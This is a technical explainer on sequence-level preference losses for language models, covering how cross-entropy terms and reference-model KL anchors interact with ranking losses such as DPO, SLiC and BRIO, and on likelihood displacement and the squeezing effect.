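# Cross-Entropy Terms and Reference-Model KL Anchors in Sequence-Level Preference Losses

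## Ranking losses, likelihood training and KL divergence

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. It follows training on a very large body of text and fine-tuning on examples of good responses. In this stage, developers train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, falls as the model gives the better response more probability relative to the worse one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Most methods add a second term to the loss, an anchor, so that the policy remains a usable text generator as it learns from the comparisons. Some anchors reward the policy for reproducing chosen texts, and others penalize it for drifting away from a frozen model.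 A little probability theory shows that these two kinds of anchor are closely related.

### The log-probability of a sequence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it turns the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these step probabilities, which is also how Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, define a policy. A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to handle comfortably, so in practice everyone takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

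$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. No term in the sum is positive, so each added token either lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each give a log-probability of −6.9 (in natural logarithms). Twenty tokens with probability 0.6 each give −10.2, which is lower even though each token is more probable. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens reverses the order, giving −0.69 for the shorter text and −0.51 for the longer one.

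That division is called length normalization. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a method for training summarizers, divides by $|y|^\alpha$ with a tunable exponent, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the plain sum and $\alpha = 1$ the average. Length normalization is older than preference training. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SLiC, describes it as a standard correction at generation time, because models tend to underestimate the likelihood of longer sentences. In a training loss, it serves a different purpose. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) points out that when the better response in a pair is longer, a loss on summed log-probabilities forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences to rank that response higher. Removing the normalization from the SimPO loss made the model drift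 towards longer and worse text.

### Supervised fine-tuning is a KL divergence in disguise

Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts with target responses and minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each target $y$. By the formula above, this is a sum of token losses. If the policy gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss; at 0.9, it adds 0.11. The loss is called cross-entropy because it compares two distributions over the vocabulary at each step, the policy's and a target. In the standard setting, as Liu and colleagues write it, the target is one-hot, meaning that it places all its probability on the actual next token, so the terms for all other tokens are zero.

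The link to the anchors runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\right]$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Now let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution from which the target responses come. Adding and subtracting $\log p_{\text{data}}$ inside the average fine-tuning loss gives

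$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[-\log p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\right]}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy of the data does not depend on $\theta$, so lowering the cross-entropy through training lowers the KL divergence from the data to the policy by the same amount. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that also covers weighted likelihood, where better responses count for more.

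Most datasets hold a single target per prompt, so the optimal policy under the equation puts probability one on that target. Liu and colleagues object that such a policy would give zero probability to every other summary, however good, and that the objective does not specify which of two imperfect summaries is better. Real networks never reach this optimum because they share weights across all prompts, and they end up spreading probability over plausible text. But the loss does not measure how they spread it, which is a by-product of generalization.

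### Forward and reverse

KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward KL, used in supervised fine-tuning, takes the data or some other target distribution as its first argument and the policy as its second. The reverse KL takes the policy first. To see how much the order matters, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of which A and B are good and C is garbage, and we compare two policies with the target.

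| | A | B | C | Forward KL (target‖policy) | Reverse KL (policy‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Broad policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Narrow policy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The broad policy is much closer to the target under forward KL, even though it produces garbage 40% of the time, while the narrow policy is closer under reverse KL, even though it has almost lost a good response. The narrow policy's forward KL is high because it hardly ever produces B, which the target produces half the time. As the policy's probability for B approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while B's contribution to reverse KL vanishes. An appendix to *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, gives both limits. Forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. A figure in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*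 (2023) shows the standard example of a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with more than one peak. Minimizing forward KL spreads the curve across all the peaks, while minimizing reverse KL places it on one.

Forward and reverse KL have the same optimum when the policy is flexible enough to match the target exactly, as Tajwar and colleagues note, so the interesting differences arise during training. They work out a single gradient step for a simple model with one free parameter per response. Up to a normalizing constant, forward KL moves the log-probability of a response in proportion to $q - p$, where $q$ is the target's probability and $p$ the policy's. Reverse KL moves it in proportion to $p\,[\log(q/p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)]$. Because of the factor $p$ in front, reverse KL does very little for a good response that the policy almost never writes. For a response with $q = 0.3$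 that the policy produces one time in a thousand, the forward KL term is about 0.3, while the reverse KL term is about 0.006 if the two distributions otherwise agree.

This follows because KL divergence averages over samples from its first argument. Forward KL averages over the target distribution, so it can be minimized using a fixed dataset, without knowing the value of $p_{\text{data}}$ for any text. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own outputs, so it directly penalizes bad text that the policy has started to write. A likelihood loss on good texts suppresses such outputs only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one. But reverse KL also requires the target's probability for each output. A dataset doesn't provide this for a new sentence, but a second language model does. An anchor made of texts therefore naturally takes the form of a cross-entropy term, and an anchor made of a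 model can take the form of a reverse KL penalty.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over responses drawn from the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, writes the RLHF objective as expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned starting model. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) accordingly classes both RLHF and DPO as reverse-KL methods. This label fits DPO's derivation better than its training, which uses a fixed set of pairs and draws no samples from the policy. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a loss on fixed pairs constrains the policy on the responses in the dataset, and that this constraint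 can tighten without reducing the KL divergence.

### Preference pairs and the two ranking losses

Likelihood training does a poor job of teaching a model to rank responses. Liu and colleagues generated candidate summaries of news articles with BART, a pretrained model, and picked the best and worst for each article by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the better summary the higher probability 54.8% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Further likelihood training on preferred responses does not help much. Tajwar and colleagues found that it raised the probability of preferred and dispreferred responses together, and the gap between them settled near zero. A loss meant to separate the two therefore has to include the dispreferred response as well.

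Its raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (w and l for winning and losing). In the setting of Rafailov and colleagues, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and human labellers choose. The quantity to increase is the log-probability margin,

$$m = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

and the common ranking losses put it through one of two functions:

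$$\text{hinge: } \max(0,\ \delta - m) \qquad\qquad \text{logistic: } -\log \sigma(\beta m), \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The hinge comes from support vector machines, a classic type of classifier. It pushes with constant force until the margin reaches $\delta$ and then stops. The logistic loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which each response has a score and the probability that one beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference in scores. With $\beta$ times the log-probability as the score, the logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood of the label on the pair. (Rafailov and colleagues call their logistic loss a binary cross-entropy for this reason. The cross-entropy there concerns a two-way label and has nothing to do with predicting tokens.)

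With $\delta = \beta = 1$, the hinge loss is 1 and the logistic loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0. At a margin of 2, the hinge loss is zero and the logistic loss is 0.13, falling to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Tang and colleagues conclude that on pairs a model can separate perfectly, the logistic loss keeps pushing the margin towards infinity with an ever smaller gradient, while the hinge loss stops changing it. $\beta$ sets how soon the gradient shrinks. At a margin of 10, the gradient is 0.005% of its maximum if $\beta = 1$, but still 27% if $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the model to move far from its starting point.

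Tang and colleagues fit DPO and SLiC into one family of losses, using a margin that subtracts from $m$ the same difference computed under a frozen model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This matches DPO, but the hinge loss of Zhao, Khalman and colleagues uses no second model. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) has a cleaner formulation, which treats the policy's probabilities as the variables and includes any frozen model in the outer function. For a given pair, the frozen model contributes a fixed number, which shifts the loss curve horizontally. *RainbowPO* (2024) goes further and treats the shape of the curve, length normalization, the frozen model and the supervised term as separate design choices, so a method's ranking loss does not determine its anchor.

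### "Reference", β and λ

The literature uses "reference" for two unrelated things. In summarization and translation, a reference is a text, usually human-written, that the output is compared with. In preference optimization, it is more often the reference model, the frozen $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues call their trained summarizer a "reference-free" evaluator because it scores a summary without comparing it with a human-written one. Meng and colleagues call their reward "reference-free" because it doesn't require a frozen model.

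The confusion extends to the formulas, which differ in the text that the cross-entropy term trains the policy to produce. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which applies SLiC to human preferences, includes a cross-entropy term on a sequence $y_{\text{ref}}$. It tests both the target text from the fine-tuning data and the best-ranked of several samples from the fine-tuned model as $y_{\text{ref}}$. *RainbowPO* describes $y_{\text{ref}}$ as an answer generated by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which fits only the sampled variant, and the comparison table of Meng and colleagues replaces it with the preferred response $y_w$.

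Greek letters are no more reliable. The table includes CPO and ORPO, two later methods that drop the reference model, with their constants as Meng and colleagues give them.

| Method | β | λ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | probability moved off the correct token (label smoothing) | hinge margin | weight of the ranking loss |
| SLiC | hinge margin | weight of the anchor | |
| SLiC-HF | hinge margin (δ in the full loss) | weight of the cross-entropy term | |
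| DPO | strength of the KL penalty | | |
| CPO | scale of the logistic margin | weight of the cross-entropy term | |
| ORPO | | weight of the ranking loss | |
| SimPO | scale of the length-normalized margin | | margin to reach |

Raising λ increases the likelihood term's relative weight in CPO but decreases it in ORPO, so advice about using a larger λ in one does not apply to the other.

A ranking loss depends on the policy only through the margin between the two responses. A policy that assigns them log-probabilities of −20 and −25 has exactly the same loss as one that assigns −60 and −65. But the second policy is $e^{40}$ times less likely to produce either response, and the lost probability has moved to other text, possibly gibberish. Preventing this shift therefore requires something besides the ranking loss.

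## Why a ranking loss alone can damage a text generator

A ranking loss depends only on the margin between two responses, and minimizing it does not reliably produce a policy that generates good text. A neural network computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, so a training step that separates the two can also raise the probability of a different response.

### What the loss permits

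Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Labellers preferred A to B, and C does not appear in the training data. The table compares two policies with the reference model they started from. The KL divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms.

| | A | B | C | Margin | −log π(A) | KL(policy‖reference model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
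| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 2.81 | 1.23 |

Both policies make A three times as likely as B, so both have a margin of ln 3, or 1.10, and every ranking loss on this pair scores them equally. DPO's frozen model doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same constant from both margins. Yet Policy 2 responds with C 92% of the time. This is a serious problem if C is gibberish rather than another good answer, and the loss can't distinguish the two cases because the pair doesn't include C. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice when BRIO, trained on its ranking loss alone, lost its ability to write summaries.

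The last two columns separate the policies, so cross-entropy and KL divergence can both serve as anchors, but they are lowest for different policies. The ranking loss is the same for every policy that gives B probability $t$, A probability $3t$, and C the remainder. Among these policies, cross-entropy on A is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The KL divergence is lowest at about 0.58, 0.19 and 0.22, close to Policy 1. As $t$ shrinks towards zero, −log π(A) grows without limit, while the KL divergence levels off at ln 5, or 1.61, because the reference model produces C a fifth of the time. A KL penalty is therefore weakest against drift towards text to which the reference model already gives a high probability.

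### Independent responses do no harm to each other

So far this only shows that Policy 2 is possible. To see whether training would go there, imagine a policy with a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C}}$$

The denominator cancels in the margin, leaving $m = z_A - z_B$. A gradient step on any ranking loss that still has a slope raises $z_A$ by some amount $\varepsilon$, lowers $z_B$ by the same amount, and leaves $z_C$ alone. For a small step, the preferred response gains

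$$\Delta \log \pi(A) \approx \varepsilon\,\bigl(1 - \pi(A) + \pi(B)\bigr)$$

which is always positive. Starting from the reference model in the table and training until the margin reaches ln 3, this policy ends at 0.62, 0.21 and 0.18. C loses a little probability because the denominator has grown. Policy 2 has the same loss, but gradient descent never heads in its direction.

The result also holds for a policy that generates text token by token, provided it keeps separate logits for every prefix. The gradients for A and B cancel on any opening tokens they share. At the first token where they differ, A's token gains probability relative to B's, and every later token of A also gains probability. The preferred response can therefore lose probability only if a gradient step on one piece of text affects another.

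In a real language model, the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt are always coupled, because one network produces the logits for every prefix and the responses usually have many words in common. Researchers have described this coupling in two ways, one based on how the model represents the two responses and the other on how a penalty changes a softmax.

### Likelihood displacement

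Several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response even as its margin over the rejected response grows. Noam Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier explanations included limited model capacity, training on many examples or tokens at once, and the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors. They asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. After a round of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. The table shows some of the pairs.

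| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

Skipping the initial fine-tuning did not prevent the falls (Llama's probability of "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10). Each fall in the table is the largest between any two steps, and some were temporary. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability in every run after five steps of training towards "No". By step 25, the probability had shifted to lower-case and spaced variants of "no", and "Yes" was no longer among the top three gainers in any run.

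The explanation starts from how a model computes its logits. It represents the text so far as a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and has another vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, the token's unembedding. The logit of $z$ is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$. With one-token responses, the margin is $(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}) \cdot h$, so a training step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary:

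$$\Delta z \;\propto\; W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

Unembeddings tend to encode meaning, and a one-dimensional example shows why that can be a problem. Three tokens lie on a single axis of negativity, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 1.5 and "Yes" at −1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −0.5, which points towards "Yes". Moving $h$ in that direction lowers the logit of "No", lowers that of "Never" 1.5 times as much, and raises that of "Yes". Fixed offsets give the three tokens starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as in the earlier table, and only $h$ can change. When the margin of "No" over "Never" reaches ln 3, "No" has a probability of 0.024, "Never" 0.008 and "Yes" 0.968. This outcome is worse than Policy 2, even though the ranking loss has fallen as intended.

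Real models are less extreme. Their embeddings have many more dimensions, and training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the preferred token back up. But the example does contain the main result of the theory, which is that displacement gets worse as the model's representations of the two responses become more alike. For longer responses, the representations that matter are the hidden embeddings at each position. Writing $H_w$ and $H_l$ for their sums over the preferred and dispreferred response, Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

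$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score simplifies the exact expression by setting the coefficient for every pair of positions to one, since most of these coefficients were found to be positive. It was tested by ranking preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and running DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, an earlier proposal that counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

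The refusal experiment applies this to safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. They preferred refusals over non-refusals, as labeled by a judge model, and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs contrasted similar responses, like "No" and "Never". One pass of DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Held-out prompts showed similar drops. Developers often accept fewer refusals in exchange for a more helpful model, but this training aimed only to increase refusals.

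Two remedies prevented the drop. One added a cross-entropy term on the preferred response to the DPO loss, with a weight chosen from 0.01, 0.1 and 1 based on the refusal rate on the training prompts. The other kept the DPO loss unchanged but trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, normalized for length because a longer dispreferred response tends to raise the score. Filtering increased refusals more than adding the cross-entropy term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more brought the drop back.

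The theory accounts for the cross-entropy term's success. With a weight of $\lambda$, the term adds $\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. This is never negative, so the term always pushes the log-probability up, though it may not push hard enough. In the one-dimensional example with a logistic loss and $\beta = 1$, a weight of 0.1 lets the probability of "No" fall to 0.10 before the gradients balance, with "Yes" at 0.84. A weight of 1 keeps "No" at 0.40 but leaves "Never" at 0.38, so the policy has learned almost nothing from the pair. When the policy can separate two responses only by moving towards a bad third one, an anchor can only trade one failure for the other, and it makes more sense to drop the pair.

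Razin and colleagues conclude that careful data selection deserves more attention, and for this dataset they are probably right. The dataset is close to a worst case, though, since most pairs set one refusal against another. The filtered runs also used roughly 18 pairs instead of about 370, so they had much less training as well as cleaner data. Plain DPO caused no displacement on human-labelled pairs that always contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, although that run used a fifth of the learning rate. The researchers also note that DPO generally improves instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

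### The squeezing effect

CHES predicts which pairs will cause displacement. It is less informative about where the probability goes in ordinary text, which Razin and colleagues leave open. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers an answer based on the softmax and the half of the DPO gradient that penalizes the dispreferred response.

Consider a single next-token distribution with probabilities $p_i$. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of token $y$ changes the logits by

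$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most probable token gets the largest boost. The table shows the result of one large step, with $\eta = 1$, on a distribution over three tokens.

| | Token P | Token Q | Token R |
|---|---|---|---|
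| Before the step | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After a penalty on R | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| After a penalty on P | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A penalty on the unlikely token R also halves the probability of Q, which was not penalized, and P gains all the probability that Q and R lose. A penalty on the likely token P has the intended effect of raising both alternatives. Ren and Sutherland call the first outcome the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that the penalized label always loses probability and that the most probable of the others always gains. The remaining labels share the gain equally if the distribution is flat, but tend to lose probability if it has a sharp peak.

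Off-policy preference data, which people or other models wrote, is prone to this problem because the policy often gives the dispreferred response a low probability from the start. Fine-tuning before DPO adds to it by sharpening the distribution. Ren and Sutherland confirmed that the longer they fine-tuned a model on preferred responses, the faster its probabilities fell once DPO began. Likelihood training before the preference stage therefore does not replace an anchor during that stage.

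C's logit did not move in the policy with independent logits because A and B were alternatives after the same prefix. In that case, apart from the direct push on A and B themselves, the reward for A lowers every logit by exactly as much as the penalty for B raises it. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. After the two responses diverge, however, their prefixes differ, and the penalty on B's later tokens has no matching reward. Shared parameters can then carry the squeeze from those prefixes to other text, including the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers the penalty on its own, and they leave its interaction with the reward to future work.

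Their language-model experiments used small models (Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models). They trained each on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of both members of the pair, answers to other prompts and strings of random words. Under DPO, all of these eventually fell. To find where the lost probability had gone, they took the most probable token at each position of the preferred response, given the correct tokens before it. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself from −130 to −90.

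This is good evidence that DPO sharpened the next-token distributions around the tokens the model already rated most likely. It is weaker evidence of degeneration, because top tokens picked one position at a time do not form a text that the model would generate. Ren and Sutherland suggest, as a possible explanation, that sharper distributions make repeated phrases more likely.

As a remedy, they fine-tune the model on both the preferred and dispreferred responses before DPO, so that DPO no longer penalizes unlikely text. The table gives the share of comparisons in which two AI judges preferred the resulting model to one with standard fine-tuning.

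| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra fine-tuning makes the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. The judges disagree about how large the improvement is, but the pattern is what the squeezing account predicts. Other responses also lose probability, and the top tokens gain it, more slowly.

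Likelihood displacement is the observed fall in the preferred response's likelihood, and the squeezing effect is one proposed mechanism for it, though some later papers use the terms as synonyms. Squeezing explains the refusal experiment less well than it explains the off-policy runs, because the models in the refusal experiment had written both responses in each pair. Similarity between the two responses explains that experiment better.

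### Measurements of negative gradients since 2025

Later work has mostly built on the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the problem to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses to which the policy already assigns very low probability. The DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but the paper argues that it often shrinks too little on these pairs, so the dispreferred response still contributes a large, noisy gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the policy's own samples, and derives a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update.

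In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) split the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target label into components along directions of different curvature, where curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. An ordinary training step multiplies a component with curvature $c$ by roughly $1 - \eta c$ (with the size of the input absorbed into $\eta$), so the gap shrinks fastest where the curvature is high. A penalty reverses the sign, so the factor becomes $1 + \eta c$ and the gap grows fastest in those same directions. In a toy problem with three classes, they trained a classifier on class 0 and then penalized class 1. Classes 1 and 2 both lost probability and only class 0 gained, as P did in the table above.

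Luo and colleagues propose a remedy based on sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters to avoid regions of high curvature. Their version takes less computation because it shifts only the output layer. To check their theory, they tracked GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B with and without sharpness-aware minimization. With it, preferred responses gained probability, dispreferred ones lost it more slowly, and the probability of the model's most confident response stopped growing. So a change to the optimizer can reduce displacement without a new term in the loss. However, the derivation assumes fixed input features, so it leaves out the changes in hidden embeddings that, according to Razin and colleagues, drive displacement.

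All of this theory concerns single updates, but a full training run contains thousands. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that extrapolating from a single update to a full run can mislead. They let a run finish, collect the final model's responses to held-out prompts, then return to earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they measure separately whether the gradients from the preferred and dispreferred responses point towards those final responses. The measure tracks the actual effect of a single step almost perfectly.

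When training consists only of penalties, as in methods for making a model forget something, the penalties consistently steer the model towards its final responses. With DPO, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that on prompts like those in the training data, the preferred responses did most of the steering in Pythia-2.8B, and the penalties made no clear contribution. On a different set of prompts, the penalties at first pushed the model away from its final responses, an effect the researchers liken to a regularizer, a term that restrains learning. Later in training the roles reversed, and the penalties did the steering. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

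These results are evidence against the idea that squeezing determines what a DPO-trained model ends up writing. They are weaker evidence against squeezing as a cause of degeneration, because Wang and colleagues tuned their DPO runs to be stable. Applying their method to a run that collapses, with the collapsed model's own output as the endpoint, could in principle resolve the question.

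## BRIO and RRHF: mixing in likelihood training

Adding a likelihood term to a sequence-level loss predates preference optimization. BRIO took the practice from machine translation, where the term slightly improved models that already worked well without it.

### The precedent in machine translation

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, started with translation models trained on likelihood and trained them further with losses on whole sentences. For each source sentence, the model proposed several translations by beam search, which extends the most probable partial texts in parallel. Each candidate $u$ had a cost of one minus its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation $t$. The loss that performed best, expected risk, weights each candidate's cost by its share of the probability:

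$$L_{\text{risk}} = \sum_{u \in U} \text{cost}(t, u)\,\frac{p(u \mid x)}{\sum_{u' \in U} p(u' \mid x)}$$

Here $U$ is the set of candidates and $p(u \mid x)$ is the exponential of the average token log-probability. Halving $p$ for every candidate leaves the loss unchanged, so expected risk, like a ranking loss, does nothing to keep the candidates probable as a group.

The table gives test scores for German-to-English translation with several ways of combining the two losses.

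| Training loss | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 32.21 |
| Risk only | 32.45 |
| One of the two, chosen at random for each sentence | 32.61 |
| One of the two, chosen by comparison with a frozen model | 32.79 |
| Weighted sum (0.3 likelihood, 0.7 risk) | 32.85 |

The weighted sum gained 0.40 over risk alone. Repeated runs in a similar comparison had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the gain is probably real but small. On a headline-writing task, the sum was ahead by 0.08 in ROUGE-1, which counts matching words, and 0.71 in ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. The frozen-model variant applied the risk loss to a sentence only if the current model's likelihood loss on it was no higher than that of a fully trained likelihood model. This is an early use of a frozen model as an anchor, although here it only decided which loss to use.

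Training on risk alone still beat training on likelihood alone, so these models remained able to translate without an anchor. This is probably because Edunov and colleagues generated new candidates each time the model revisited a sentence. If the model had begun to favour gibberish, the gibberish would have appeared among the candidates and been penalized.

Training collapsed when they added the human translation to the candidates. The model could then learn to assign low probability to nearly everything while keeping the human translation slightly more probable than the other candidates, which ruined the candidates it generated next. So they left the human translation out.

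Generating candidates in advance instead of during training made training 26 times faster but lowered the weighted sum's score from 32.85 to 32.44. BRIO and RRHF mostly use fixed candidates, so they lose the correction that candidates generated during training provide.

### BRIO's loss

For each news article, BRIO's starting model writes 16 candidate summaries before training begins. It uses diverse beam search, a version of beam search that pushes the candidates apart. ROUGE against the human-written reference text then ranks them from $y_1$, the best, to $y_{16}$. The policy's score for a candidate, $f(y)$, is its log-probability divided by $|y|^{\alpha}$, and the ranking loss sums a hinge over all 120 pairs:

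$$L_{\text{ctr}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j > i} \max\bigl(0,\ f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j - i)\lambda\bigr)$$

The required margin grows with the difference in rank. The best summary has to beat the second by $\lambda$ and the last by $15\lambda$. The full loss adds cross-entropy on the reference text:

$$L = L_{\text{xent}} + \gamma L_{\text{ctr}}$$

The reference text is not among the ranked candidates, but the cross-entropy term is low only when the model gives that text a high probability. The solution Edunov and colleagues encountered, in which every text is improbable and the human text slightly less so, would therefore have a high loss.

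Liu and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on CNN/DailyMail, a large set of news articles with summaries, starting from BART.

| γ | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 | 21.17 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 46.01 | 22.22 |
| 10 | 47.22 | 23.31 |
| 100 | 47.78 | 23.55 |
| 1000 | 46.83 | 22.17 |
| ranking loss only, as a reranker | 47.28 | 22.93 |

In the last row, BART writes the candidates and the trained model only selects one, because it can no longer generate summaries itself. The score shows that the model learned to judge summaries from the ranking loss, and isn't evidence that BRIO works almost as well without cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues give neither a ROUGE score nor a sample for the summaries this model writes itself, so the damage is unmeasured in the best-known example of a ranking loss destroying a generator. The closest measurement is from the run with $\gamma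 = 1000$, which lost about one ROUGE-1 point from the peak but still scored much higher than BART.

According to the BRIO paper, the ranking loss scores only whole sequences, and the token-level term keeps probability balanced across each sequence. Suppose a poor 50-token summary has to lose 5 nats of log-probability. Each token could become 10% less likely, or one token could fall to under 1% of its former probability while the other 49 stay the same. Both changes have the same effect on $f$. But a generator chooses tokens one at a time, so a sharp drop at one position can change everything that follows, including in other texts that use the same phrase. Cross-entropy penalizes low probability at each position of the reference text, so it discourages such drops wherever they would affect that text. It also limits the separate problem of likelihood displacement.

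BRIO's token probabilities stayed sensible. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's average confidence in its tokens was 0.74, but only 37% of them matched the reference text. With BRIO, confidence fell to 0.67 and accuracy rose to 43%. The squeezing effect would have raised confidence. Liu and colleagues report these figures only for the combined loss, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement is due to the anchor.

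The anchor also trains the model to reproduce flaws in its target texts. Of the 11,490 reference texts in the test set, 331 contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. BART reproduced it in 96 summaries. BRIO never did, even though its cross-entropy term still trained it on human-written summaries from the same source. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely scored well on ROUGE, so the ranking loss pushed them down.

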